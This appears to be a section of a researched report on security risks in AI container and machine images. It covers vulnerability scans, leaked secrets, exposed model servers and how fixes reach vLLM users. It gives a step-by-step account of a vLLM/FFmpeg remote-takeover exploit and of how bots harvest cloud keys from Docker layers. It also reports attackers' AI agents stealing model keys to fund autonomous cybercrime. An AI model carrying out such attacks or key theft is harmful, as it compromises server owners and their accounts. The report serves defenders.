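| Container and task | Original size | Size after removal | Vulnerabilities before | Vulnerabilities after |
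|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, serving a language model | 8.43 GB | 2.25 GB | 887 | 8 |
| PyTorch, tuning a language model | 8.52 GB | 1.74 GB | 390 | 20 |
| TorchServe, serving a language model | 4.54 GB | 1.90 GB | 693 | 46 |
| NVIDIA's PyTorch image, tuning a language model | 15.10 GB | 3.28 GB | 1,836 | 346 |
| NVIDIA's TensorFlow image, training an image model | 11.50 GB | 4.05 GB | 2,641 | 900 |

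Across all 15 containers, unused files made up 36–80% of the size and 66–99% of the reported vulnerabilities. Size and vulnerability count weren't closely related, since machine-learning packages took up most of the space but small general-purpose packages had most of the vulnerabilities. Deleting a few megabytes of system tools can therefore shorten a scan report much more than deleting gigabytes of GPU libraries.

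These containers were tested on one task each, so a file that looked unnecessary could be needed for another task. Attackers usually can't reach an unused program through the model server, but they can run it once they have broken into the container.

Removing files from an image makes it harder to scan. Grype and Trivy rely partly on the operating system's records of installed packages, which the tool deleted because no model needed them. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own check, which looked for the specific files behind each reported flaw. A scanner that found no package records in a slimmed-down image could report few flaws only because it couldn't identify the contents.

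Few of the reported flaws were in the machine-learning packages. The scan found one in PyTorch, for example, but 218 in an NVIDIA build of TensorFlow. Zhang and colleagues asked whether such packages were more secure or had just received less attention.

More recent evidence suggests that attention was at least part of the reason. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories related to large language models. The most common weaknesses were old ones. Code injection, in which an attacker's input runs as code, appeared 24 times. Command injection and unsafe deserialization each appeared 22 times. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered, which can also run the attacker's code. One advisory reported this flaw in vLLM.

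A flaw in the inference server is more urgent than most findings on a scan report. The server processes requests from other computers, so an attacker may be able to reach its code directly. A single entry for the server can be easy to miss in the long list of flaws in the base image.

### What AI projects ask an installer to fetch

AI images are built largely from packages listed in the projects' own dependency files. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the repositories of 52 open-source language models in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They identified 482 Python packages and 890 known vulnerabilities affecting them. They could check versions only in the 33 projects with dependency files, and 25 of those (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version.

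A project can request an exact version of a package or a range of versions. Of the exact requests, 19.8% were for a vulnerable version, and 28.5% of the ranges included one. For example, the project for StarCoder, a model for writing code, required exactly Transformers 4.28.1, which has known flaws. Across the projects, 18 of the 22 requests for Transformers included a vulnerable version.

The higher figure for ranges is a misleading measure of risk. An installer normally picks the newest version that a range allows, so it may choose a safe version even if the range also includes vulnerable ones. If the request names an exact flawed version, the installer picks that version every time until someone changes the request.

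The median vulnerability went undisclosed for 56.2 months after the first affected version was released, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. Until disclosure, a scanner would have had no entry to match. These figures are only partly informative about vLLM images, because 71% of the flaws were in TensorFlow, the web framework Django and the server administration tool Ansible, and vLLM uses PyTorch instead of TensorFlow.

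The researchers also studied source repositories rather than images. Whoever builds an image can override the dependency versions a project specifies, and the image will also contain flaws in operating system packages, which a Python dependency file doesn't list.

### Downloads that no digest covers

A scanner that reads an image's files also misses anything the image downloads later. *Uncontained Danger*, the study that found outside dependencies in 13% of images, used a system called DockerGym to look for such downloads.

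The researchers collected about 200,000 Docker Hub images, including the 10,000 most popular and many community images with names similar to those of official ones. DockerGym gave each image its own isolated network, started it with standard options and recorded its traffic for two minutes. In other runs, it scanned the running container for open services, or used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write a start command from the image's documentation.

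In the first run, 23,189 of 173,683 images contacted the internet, and 10,188 looked up public domain names. The most common destination was npmjs.org, the JavaScript package site, followed by two sites belonging to Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds, and then GitHub.

These numbers are probably too low. Of the 1,948 images that looked up domain names when run with generated commands, 572 had looked up none when run with the standard options. The generated commands also stopped some images from starting properly, so neither method found everything. Both would also miss downloads that happen after the first two minutes or only when a user asks for them.

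A digest doesn't fix the problem because it doesn't cover what the image's programs download when they run. If a Dockerfile downloads a package during the build, the package becomes part of a layer, and the digest covers it. But if a program in the finished image downloads an update each time it starts, the digest stays the same whatever the server sends. A user can therefore scan the image, record its digest, run exactly that image a year later and still end up with malicious code.

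The attacker may not have to break into the server. In the first run, 82 images looked up domain names that anyone could have registered. Some of these domains had expired. Others were placeholders such as `sql.data`, which a publisher expected users to replace, but `.data` is a real top-level domain, so someone could register the name.

The researchers registered four such domains, which three of the images used, and monitored them for two months. Excluding web crawlers and other scanners, 311 computers tried to connect. The researchers closed each connection without sending anything back, so they don't know what an attacker could have made those computers do.

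In the first run, 1,244 images also made requests over unencrypted HTTP, which leaves the reply open to tampering. Most of the compressed files that images requested this way contained programs.

For a vLLM image, the obvious later download is the model. A user can request a fixed revision of the model's repository, which pins the weights roughly as a digest pins an image. A more general protection is to block the container's internet access except to the addresses it needs. *Uncontained Danger* recommends this kind of restriction, which also limits where a hostile image can send stolen data. Users can also download the weights in advance and run the server without internet access.

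### How accurate is an image's list of components?

An SBOM (software bill of materials) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, usually with their versions, suppliers and licences. The publisher can create one while building the image, or anyone can create one from the finished image. A tool reads each layer, looks for the records that package managers leave behind, and lists what it finds in a file, in one of two common formats, CycloneDX or SPDX.

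The list is useful when someone discovers a new problem. After the March attack on LiteLLM, for example, a company with an SBOM for every image could have searched the SBOMs for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 without downloading and scanning each image again. A scanner can also read an SBOM instead of the image, but it won't report problems in any component the SBOM omits.

Tests of SBOM tools give mixed results. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that when Syft and Trivy were given lock files, which record the exact version of every package a project installs, their package lists completely matched the reference lists. The reference lists came from the same lock files, so the test shows that the tools read these files accurately, but not whether they can identify what is in an image without one.

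Results are worse under less favourable conditions. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that tools were moderately accurate at listing the packages of Python projects, but poor at reporting details such as the supplier and the licence. Two of the better tools agreed on only 33% of the packages.

A longer component list isn't necessarily more accurate. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compared the lists that tools produced for source code projects with lists the researchers had made by hand. For Python and Java projects, GitHub's tool reported more components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's missed fewer real components and included fewer wrong ones. *SBOMproof* (2025) examined operating system packages in container images and found that changing the SBOM tool or the scanner substantially changed both the number and the type of security problems reported.

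Scanners can disagree even when they use the same SBOM, but the SBOM clearly affects their findings too. Churakova and colleagues gave several scanners the same SBOM and got very different findings. They claim this rules out SBOM quality as the reason scanners disagree, but when Grype used an SBOM from Docker Scout, its findings overlapped by less than 8% with those from its direct scan of the same images.

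The contents of AI images are likely to be harder to list than those of the average image. vLLM's maintainers compile parts of it, and a builder may copy in patched source code or a library without using a package manager. An SBOM tool may find no record of such files. A publisher that creates the SBOM during the build can include them, because it knows what it added.

### What does a supplier's "not affected" mean?

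A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement is a supplier's claim about whether a particular vulnerability affects its product. It gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. To decide on a status, the supplier's engineers have to find out whether the product contains the flawed code and whether an attacker could make that code run.

A scanner can read these statements and hide the findings that don't apply. If the publisher of the TensorFlow image had marked the 462 findings in `linux-libc-dev` as not affecting its container, users could have focused on the other 425.

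Some scanners also generate VEX reports automatically, and Churakova and colleagues tested these. No engineer has examined the findings, so a status in such a report still comes from matching versions. In 32 randomly chosen images, Docker Scout marked 1,266 vulnerabilities as affecting the software, and Trivy marked 7,767. Two of the seven tools gave no status.

Nobody seems to have tested the accuracy of suppliers' own statements about flaws on a large scale. A supplier has more information about its product than a scanner does, but it also saves work by deciding that a flaw doesn't matter. Its statement is more useful if it explains why the flaw doesn't apply, because a user can check the reason.

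A "not affected" status also covers only the product as the supplier shipped it. A library that is unused in a publisher's inference image may become reachable when a user builds on that image and adds a program that calls it. The user's scanner might still hide the finding because of the publisher's statement, so the user has to check whether the statement applies to the new image.

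## What secrets and unsafe settings are left inside images?

Scanners that look for published flaws aren't designed to find a publisher's own mistakes, such as a password left in a file or a server that accepts requests from anyone. Some of these mistakes harm the publisher, such as a leaked cloud key that lets strangers into its account. Others harm users, because anyone can download the image and read the passwords and keys that users' copies rely on.

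### Why deleting a file doesn't remove it

Developers often keep passwords and API keys in a file called `.env`. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer to an online service. Suppose a Dockerfile contains these two lines:

```
COPY .env /app/.env
RUN ./build.sh && rm /app/.env
```

The first line creates a layer that contains the file. The second runs a build script that needs the keys, then deletes the file. But Docker can't change a finished layer, so it adds a new layer with a marker that hides the file from programs in the container. Anyone can still download the earlier layer from the registry and open the file.

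The publisher therefore has to keep the secret out of every layer. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), researchers at the security company Binarly, mention two ways to do this in their talk *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*. A `.dockerignore` file lists files that Docker must not copy. A multi-stage build does the work in a temporary image and copies only the finished files into the published image.

Developers copy many secrets into images by accident. According to Techzine, they create `.env` files while testing on their own computers and then include them in the image. Some publishers put secrets in environment variables instead, which is no safer because Docker writes these variables into a small configuration file that anyone can download without the layers.

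*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023) found that private keys more often come from commands that run during the build. A server uses a private key to prove its identity to visitors. A harmless-looking command that generates a new key runs only once, when the publisher builds the image, so every user gets the same key.

Temporary credentials can leak too. Pagani and Ivanov found access tokens from GitLab, a service for storing code and running builds, in image layers. Each token worked only until its build job finished, but the job published the image before then. Someone watching for new images could use the token before the job ended, while a later scan would find only an expired one.

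### Machine images that keep their maker's keys

To make a machine image, a publisher typically sets up a virtual machine and saves a copy of its disk. The copy includes anything left on the disk, such as the history of typed commands.

An image may also include its maker's login key. People usually log in to Linux servers over SSH with a pair of keys, keeping the private key on their own computer and putting the public key in a list on the server. If the maker's public key is still in that list, the maker can log in to any machine started from the image, as long as the network allows the connection. Amazon can add the user's key when the machine starts, but that doesn't remove the maker's.

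Researchers studied this problem on Amazon's cloud long before AI images became common. *AmazonIA* (Bugiel et al., 2011) describes extracting passwords and keys from public machine images, including credentials that let a stranger start virtual machines at the publisher's expense. *A Security Analysis of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud Service* (Balduzzi et al., 2012) examined more than 5,000 public images and found that about 22% contained leftover credentials that would have let someone else log in. The researchers also recovered deleted files from almost all the Linux images they tested for this, because a deleted file's contents normally stay on the disk until overwritten.

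Amazon responded with instructions for sharing images safely. In 2023 it began blocking public sharing by default in new accounts. This prevents accidental publication but doesn't remove secrets or unsafe settings from an image that its maker chooses to share. The 22% figure is too old to describe today's catalogue.

### How quickly do attackers find a leaked key?

Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University leaked keys on purpose. Over four months, they published 300 copies of the official image of nginx, a web server, on eight registries. Each copy contained decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't advertise the images anywhere.

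The first 100 images went to Docker Hub. Someone used the first AWS key 7.86 seconds after its image went up, and the median delay was 51 seconds. Attackers had used 93% of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15. Docker Hub's download counter runs five or six minutes late, so a publisher watching it would usually have noticed the downloads only after attackers had used the key.

The researchers reconstructed how the bots probably work:

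1. A bot asks Docker Hub for its public list of new and updated images.
2. It fetches an image's manifest and uses the build history to guess which layers hold credentials.
3. It downloads only those layers and searches them for text that looks like a key.
4. It sends AWS a harmless request that asks who owns the key, which shows whether the key works.

The bots almost never started the images. Hidden alarms would have alerted the researchers if someone had, but none went off in the first round and only three went off among the 200 images in the second.

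The AWS keys were used in more than 140,000 requests from over 5,000 internet addresses. About half of those addresses stopped after checking who owned the keys. One attacker can use many addresses, so there may have been fewer attackers than addresses. AndreyEx's *Утечки ключей в Docker Hub*, a Russian-language account, reports that nearly all use of the AWS keys came from images on Docker Hub, so the speeds may not apply to other registries.

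Thieves took longer to exploit the AI keys. They tested the OpenAI keys soon after each upload and then left them alone for weeks. About a month after the last upload, someone made 143 requests with one key in less than a day, which used over 18 million tokens (the small pieces of text that AI companies bill for) and emptied the account. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis speculate that thieves resold the keys in the meantime.

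In the second round, the researchers restricted what some of the AI keys could do. Nobody tried to spend tokens with the restricted keys, which suggests that the bots check permissions first. Restricting permissions therefore seems worthwhile, although a thief could still use whatever access remains.

The experiment lost only about $60 in AI credits because the accounts held little money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lost far more in a theft that didn't involve an image. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, an attacker took a key from a METR server whose login check had silently failed, then used $600,000 worth of credits donated by the model's developer over three weeks. METR didn't notice because it often runs large experiments.

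A thief can copy a key from a leaked image before the developer deletes the image, and can keep using the key until it is revoked. Techzine reports a study by the security company Flare in which about 25% of developers removed the secret from their container within one or two days, but 75% didn't revoke the key.

Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis propose that registries check each upload for common key formats and warn the publisher. They also suggest requiring a login to see the list of newest images. That would make bots easier to limit, though attackers could still open accounts.

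### How many images contain a real secret?

Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 8.5% of the 337,171 images they analysed. ChimangoScan, the Docker Hub survey by Kapelinski and colleagues, flagged possible secrets in 76.9% of its images. The percentages differ mainly because only Dahlmanns and colleagues filtered their matches before counting.

Both teams searched for text that looked like a key, a method that produces many false matches. The most common match in the study by Dahlmanns and colleagues was an example key from Amazon's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times. The researchers removed examples, known test keys and files in places where software libraries usually keep test material. This left 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets.

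Kapelinski and colleagues instead drew a random sample of 1,100 detections and checked each by hand. Only three looked like live credentials. The other 99.7% were mostly package checksums and other operating system data, along with test files and placeholders.

The 99.7% is a share of detections, so it doesn't mean that 99.7% of images are free of secrets. ChimangoScan's secret detector produced about 4.9 million detections. If three in every 1,100 are real, that makes about 13,400 real secrets. They could be spread across 8.5% of the 52,895 images, at about three per image, or concentrated in far fewer. A sample with only three real credentials can't show which is true.

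The 8.5% figure is also uncertain because Dahlmanns and colleagues counted a secret as valid if it passed their filters, and for ethical reasons they never tried the API keys. Private keys made up 94% of the total, and some may have been test keys that the filters missed. However, 95% of the private keys each appeared only in one owner's images, whereas a library's test key would normally appear in many people's images.

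Pagani and Ivanov searched images from more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts and found 98,816 possible secrets. More than 50,000 of these came from seven files of application data. They tested API keys by sending harmless requests to the services that issued them. The services accepted 199 keys, of which 81 were for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic.

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
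| Dahlmanns and colleagues | keys and tokens left after filtering | 8.5% of 337,171 images |
| Kapelinski and colleagues, raw scan | any text that a detector flagged | 76.9% of 52,895 images |
| Kapelinski and colleagues, hand check | flagged text that looked like a live credential | 3 of 1,100 detections |
| Pagani and Ivanov | API keys that still worked | 199 keys |

The 199 keys are a minimum. Pagani and Ivanov could test only some types of credential, and some keys that failed may have worked when the image was new.

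Flare's total is much higher. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, reports more than 10,000 images with leaked secrets. eSecurity Planet's *Flare Finds 10,000 Docker Hub Images Exposing Sensitive Secrets* adds that the study found nearly 4,000 exposed keys for AI models. Binarly's tested keys are firmer evidence, because Flare sells a service that finds leaked credentials and some of the secrets it counted may no longer have worked. Both studies suggest that AI keys now make up a substantial share of the leaks.

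### Harm to the publisher and harm to the user

A leaked API key mainly harms its owner. Pagani and Ivanov found two GitHub tokens that never expired in public development images from Apache projects. The tokens could be used to change the source code of two Apache database programs, Doris and Impala. Another image contained a Terraform token with administrative access to 27 organisations. Leaks like these can eventually harm users too, as happened when stolen credentials led to the poisoned LiteLLM releases.

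A private key left in an image directly harms users if the image's programs use it. If a thousand people run servers from an image that contains a ready-made key for encrypted connections, an attacker can copy the key from the public image and impersonate any of those servers to visitors who trust the key. The servers' owners would see nothing wrong, since their connections are still encrypted.

Dahlmanns and colleagues found 275,269 internet hosts using 740 of the leaked private keys. Pagani and Ivanov later found about 200,000 hosts using 583 keys from their own collection, but roughly 80,000 of these used keys already known from two models of network device. A match shows that a host's key is public, but the host may not have got it from an image. Some cases point more clearly to an unchanged default. For example, 17,500 hosts used a ready-made key from one supplier of software for MQTT,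 a protocol that connected devices use to exchange messages.

Unlike flawed libraries, secrets rarely spread from one image to another. Of the secrets shared by several owners, Dahlmanns and colleagues traced only 95 private keys and 19 API secrets to a common base image. Most of the harm therefore falls on the image's publisher and the people who run it.

An attacker can also plant a login key in an image. The Cloud Security Alliance summarises a warning from Sysdig that such a key lets the attacker in once someone deploys the container. A search for private keys could miss it, because the attacker needs to leave only the public key in the image.

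### Settings that make a break-in worse

ChimangoScan found at least one unsafe setting in 98.0% of images, but this number is nearly meaningless. The most common finding was about Docker Content Trust, a signature system that few people use and Docker is shutting down. The next most common was the lack of a health check, an instruction that tells Docker how to test whether a program still responds. Health checks matter more for reliability than for security.

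Some of the less common findings are more serious:

| Finding | Share of images |
|---|---|
| No dedicated user, so programs run as root by default | 79.1% |
| A credential in an environment variable or file | 19.5% |
| An account with an empty password | 9.2% |
| `sudo`, a tool for running commands as an administrator | 7.9% |

Running as root matters once an attacker has broken into the server program, because they then control everything in the container and have a better chance of escaping to the host. vLLM's main image, among others, runs as root by default. Users can often choose another account when they start a container, but the program may then fail because it can't write to its own folders.

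An empty password is dangerous mainly if the container accepts logins or an attacker is already inside. `sudo` is a problem if the publisher has set it up to work without a password. IT-Online's *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities* (2026), which reports an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, describes passwordless `sudo` as a common way for an attacker to become root.

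Kaspersky also warns about default passwords in environment variables. The publisher expects users to replace them, but the image works even if they don't, so they can easily forget. ChimangoScan's 19.5% may include harmless placeholders of this kind, because Kapelinski and colleagues manually checked only a different detector's results.

### Model servers without a login

Many AI servers accept requests from anyone who can reach them unless the operator adds a login. vLLM, for example, requires a key only if the operator sets one. This is reasonable when only the owner's computer can reach the server, but running it in a container can expose it more widely. The server normally has to accept connections from outside the container, and Docker's usual option for opening a port makes that port available on all of the host's network addresses. Without a firewall, a server meant for one developer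 may be open to the whole internet.

The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes malware that finds exposed AI servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Its targets include the local model runner Ollama, the image generator ComfyUI and the chat interface Open WebUI. The malware collects cloud keys from environment variables, `.env` files and Docker's settings file, which can contain registry passwords.

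The operator's control panel listed 3,811 unique AWS keys. No outside party has confirmed this count, and other figures on the panel contradict each other. XLab, the research team that discovered the malware, measured the attacks separately and found that 30% targeted Docker control interfaces, 22% targeted Jenkins, and less than 1% targeted AI tool servers. The attackers were interested in AI servers but relied mostly on older weaknesses.

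AI tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside programs, in which login is optional. Censys, an internet-scanning company, counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May, though better scanning may explain part of the increase. About 90 of the services in the April count advertised a tool that runs commands, which could give a caller control of the machine if the service has no login. These totals exclude ordinary model servers, and a reachable service may still require a login.

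Attackers can also steal keys from exposed AI applications. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found attackers using AI agents to take model keys from programs such as LiteLLM and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. The campaign began on 3 October 2026. The agents tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool, which was used to run the models for further thefts.

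Attackers' AI agents searched container images for credentials and used default administrator passwords and unfinished installations, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. Amazon learned this from the agents' own records, which they sent to its decoy servers. It couldn't verify every theft recorded there and warned that the attackers may not have breached every target listed.

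A user who needs a model server only on their own machine can avoid this exposure by changing Docker's port option from `-p 8000:8000` to `-p 127.0.0.1:8000:8000`, which makes Docker accept connections only from that machine. A server that other people need to reach should have a login, and its operator should replace any passwords that came with the image before putting it online.

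## Who has to patch an image after it ships?

Users can change a port option or a default password themselves, but nobody can patch a published image in place. Any change produces a new image with a new digest, and the old one keeps its flaws. The publisher therefore has to build a replacement, and every user has to switch to it.

### Six owners between a fix and a server

Publishing a replacement image doesn't change containers that are already running. Docker starts a container from an image and adds a temporary layer for any files the container changes. An administrator can upgrade a package inside a running container, but the upgrade goes into that layer and disappears when the container is replaced, which Kubernetes does routinely.

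A virtual machine keeps its disk, so an administrator can update it like any other computer. But the next machine started from the same image will have the old software. A service that starts extra machines when traffic rises can bring back a flaw its staff fixed a month earlier.

A fix in a library usually has to pass through these hands:

1. The library's authors release a fixed version.
2. The publisher of the base image, such as NVIDIA or Ubuntu's maker Canonical, rebuilds it with the fixed library.
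3. The framework's authors, such as the PyTorch team, release a version that works with the fix.
4. The publisher of the AI image, such as the vLLM project, rebuilds its image on top of the new parts.
5. A company that has added its own files to that image rebuilds its derived image.
6. Whoever operates the server replaces the running containers.

No owner can make the next one act, so a delay at any step leaves the server vulnerable. Some products add a step. DigitalOcean's *vLLM 0.27.1 + vLLM-Omni (ROCm 7.14)* describes a cloud machine image that runs vLLM in a container. To get a vLLM fix to new customers, the company has to update the container and then publish a new machine image that includes it.

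### A video flaw that started in FFmpeg

vLLM can serve models that accept pictures and video. Until January 2026, an attacker without a login could take over a server that handled video, by combining a leak in vLLM with an older flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video. vLLM reached FFmpeg through OpenCV, an image-processing library whose Python package contains its own copy of FFmpeg.

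Orca Security, a cloud security company, explains how the attack on this flaw, CVE-2026-22778, works:

1. The attacker sends a broken picture. The library that reads pictures produces an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returns the message to the attacker. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to stop attackers from guessing where things are. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, this leak cuts the guesses needed from 4 billion to about eight.
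2. The attacker sends a link to a video on their own server, and vLLM downloads it.
3. A setting in the video makes FFmpeg write brightness data into the smaller space meant for colour data. In a frame of 150 by 64 pixels, 9,600 bytes go into a space of 2,400, and the other 7,200 overwrite neighbouring memory.
4. The overwritten memory includes the address of a function that FFmpeg calls when it has finished with the data. The attacker substitutes the address of a function that runs system commands.

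The fix took very different amounts of time to reach different users:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Researchers report the FFmpeg flaw |
| 8 September 2025 | The FFmpeg flaw becomes public |
| 18 January 2026 | OpenCV's Python package reaches version 4.13 |
| 24 January | vLLM releases the fixed version, 0.14.1 |
| 2 February | The vLLM flaw becomes public |
| 27 February | Red Hat releases a fixed image in its 3.2 line |
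| 25 June | Red Hat releases a fixed image in its 3.3 line |

The first two dates come from Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*, which covers the FFmpeg flaw. The flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected. OpenCV's date comes from *opencv-python* on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for small computers.

vLLM probably got the repaired decoder through OpenCV 4.13. Orca Security says vLLM 0.14.1 fixed both flaws, and the package list from vLLM (2026) shows that a later version requires OpenCV 4.13 or newer. If so, the fix took more than four months to get from FFmpeg's public disclosure into OpenCV, which most vLLM users had probably never thought about, and then six days to get into vLLM.

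The vLLM maintainers released the fix nine days before disclosing the flaw, so users who updated promptly were protected before the attack became public. Orca Security's advice, written around the time of disclosure, directs Docker users to the official image `v0.14.1`, so that image was probably released soon after the patched package.

Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, rebuilds vLLM into its own images. It announced the February image in *RHSA-2026:3461* (2026), 34 days after vLLM's release. The notice lists 40 CVE numbers, some from 2023, so customers received many fixes at once.

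Customers on the 3.3 line appear to have waited until June for the fix. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:30089* (2026) lists the flaw among the fixes in version 3.3.5, and NVD marks earlier 3.3 images as affected. Part of the delay may be in record-keeping, because Red Hat added the 3.3 line to the NVD entry only in late June, and an earlier 3.3 image could have contained the repaired code.

### Installing the package or running the image

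Someone who installed vLLM with Python's package installer could fix the server by upgrading vLLM and restarting the server. The installer would also replace any dependency too old for the new version. But this user has to maintain the operating system, Python and the CUDA libraries, which an image user gets from the publisher.

Someone running the official image under the tag `v0.14.0` had to change the tag, download the new image and start a new container. This is about as easy as upgrading the package, and the image's other components come in compatible versions.

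The `latest` tag, which appears in vLLM's example command, doesn't guarantee an up-to-date image. If a computer already has an image with that tag, `docker run` normally uses the stored copy without checking the registry for a newer one, so a user can restart a server every week for months and still run the same old image.

A derived image takes more care to patch. vLLM's two-line recipe for adding audio support includes the version number twice, for the base image and for the package installed on top. A user who updated only the first line would build on the fixed image and then install the old, vulnerable vLLM over it.

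Updating the operating system inside the image wouldn't have helped either, because Ubuntu's FFmpeg package is separate from the copy inside OpenCV. Even the Ubuntu package was often unfixed. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a fix for version 24.04, but marks 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04 as ignored because adapting the fix was "too intrusive". The fixed package's version number indicates that it is part of Ubuntu Pro, a subscription service, so an ordinary rebuild might not have installed it. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* listed three releases as vulnerable in early 2026.

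Other measures offered limited protection. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* says no workaround met the company's standards for ease of use and stability. Orca Security suggested switching off video support or keeping the server off untrusted networks, and said servers without video or multimodal models weren't affected. An API key wasn't enough because an attacker could trigger the flaw through one route before vLLM checked the key.

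A downstream publisher can sometimes remove the flawed part instead of waiting for an upstream fix. Unstructured makes software that extracts text from documents, and its images had inherited 14 known FFmpeg flaws through OpenCV. In Unstructured's *replace PyPI opencv wheels with ffmpeg-free builds in Dockerfiles*, a developer replaced OpenCV with a version compiled without FFmpeg and checked that text recognition still worked. The publisher of a video server couldn't remove FFmpeg as easily.

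Some flaws affect the image but not the package. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54232* describes one in vLLM's Dockerfiles before version 0.22.1. The build looked for a package in more than one index, which can let an attacker upload a package with the expected name to the public one. The attacker's code would then run as root during the build and could end up in the finished image. An attacker couldn't use the flaw against a running server, and it didn't affect people who installed the vLLM package without building from those Dockerfiles.

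According to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.22.1*, vLLM's maintainers changed the build to stop fetching that package from the extra index. The corrected Dockerfile doesn't fix existing images, so anyone who built one from the old recipe would have to check what it contains and rebuild it.

Sometimes no owner in the chain has a fix to pass on. Intel discloses in *0.21.0*, the release notes for its vLLM image, that the image contains diskcache 5.6.3, a storage library with a known flaw that its developers hadn't fixed. vLLM 0.21.0 requires exactly that version. Rebuilding the image won't remove the flaw unless someone repairs the library or changes vLLM to work without it.

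### What publishers promise

vLLM aims for frequent releases but doesn't appear to maintain old ones. An answer on the project's forum, in *New VLLM Release*, gives a general goal of one release every two weeks, with nightly builds in between. The project did better than that in early 2026, with 15 releases between 20 January and 15 May. In late 2025 it went 46 days without one.

vLLM's release list shows no fixes for an older line of versions once the next line has appeared. The flaw described above entered vLLM in version 0.8.3 in April 2025, so a user still on that version had to accept more than nine months of other changes to get the fix. Security fixes for dependencies also arrive in new vLLM versions. According to release notes reproduced by FList, version 0.15.1 updated a web library and a data-format library for security and also changed how some models run.

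In a passage quoted in curiouscloud's blog post *AMI ing for Trust*, Amazon tells customers that it can't vouch for machine images shared by other customers and that anyone who uses them does so at their own risk. Amazon recommends treating these images like any other foreign code.

According to its documentation, Amazon deprecates public images no later than two years after their creation, which hides them from most searches. But anyone who has stored an image's identifier can still start machines from it, and deprecation doesn't patch machines that are already running.

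Amazon's own deep-learning images come with a stronger commitment. AWS publishes fixes as new dated images, such as the July 2026 release, which changed 24 packages, and its support policy sets an end date for patches to each framework version. The customer still has to move to the new image or update the running machine.

Amazon's seller guide for AWS Marketplace requires machine images to pass a scan for malware and known vulnerabilities and to use supported operating systems. Amazon can delist products that no longer comply. These are useful minimum standards, but delisting an image doesn't replace it on customers' machines.

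NVIDIA sells longer support through its paid AI Enterprise suite, which has three types of release branch. Feature branches get new versions about monthly, with fixes in the next release. Production branches get security fixes for nine months, and long-term branches get them for three years. A customer who needs stability therefore pays for fixes to older software, which vLLM's free releases don't offer.

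A promise of active maintenance can be vaguer. Intel's *vLLM* lists its image as receiving "regular updates" but gives no deadline for security fixes. Intel released the image on 26 June 2026, six weeks after the vLLM version it contains came out. Customers can at least plan a move around NVIDIA's nine months.

Volunteers and academic labs usually don't promise to patch their images. Common open-source licences provide software "as is", without a warranty. A lab may publish an image alongside a paper so that others can repeat its experiments, and the student who built it may leave soon afterwards. The lab may then have nobody with the account password or the time to rebuild the image.

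The lab also has a reason to leave the image alone, because updating PyTorch could change the results the image is meant to reproduce. A sensible compromise is to keep the original as an archive, mark it clearly as unmaintained and advise people not to connect it to the internet. Even a lab that wants to update its image may struggle to rebuild it, since more than a quarter of the image builds that Malka and colleagues retried had stopped working within two years.

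### Evidence of delay

Kapelinski and colleagues found higher flaw counts in older Docker Hub images, which suggests that many images go unpatched for long periods. But those counts don't show whether a server is still running an old image, so they can't measure the last step of the chain.

Commercial backing isn't a reliable sign of better maintenance. CybersecAsia's *Five years on, vulnerabilities can remain hidden in containerized software despite patching* (2026) cites a 2020 study of 2,500 Docker Hub images in which official images generally had fewer vulnerabilities than certified ones. That comparison is old, and Docker has changed its programmes since then.

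The best evidence on the projects behind language models comes from Liu and colleagues, who searched the GitHub history of 52 projects for accepted changes that dealt with vulnerabilities and found them in only nine (17.3%). Of these changes, 79% updated a dependency. Half of the package updates came within 11 days of the release of a fixed version.

The two results are consistent if a few projects fix flaws quickly while most do nothing. But the search relied on words such as "security" and "CVE", so it would have missed a routine update that happened to remove a flaw. The figure therefore measures the share of projects that visibly manage security flaws, which is probably lower than the share that ever update a flawed package. Some of the 52 projects are also research code that their authors may never have intended to maintain.

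No one seems to have published a measurement of how long AI servers keep running outdated images, but the vLLM case gives a sense of the range. A user of the official release could have had the fix nine days before the flaw became public, a Red Hat 3.2 customer got it 25 days after, and a 3.3 customer may have waited 143 days.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security duties for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. It has no separate category for images, but it still applies to software that a company ships in one. The Act places most of these duties on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name.

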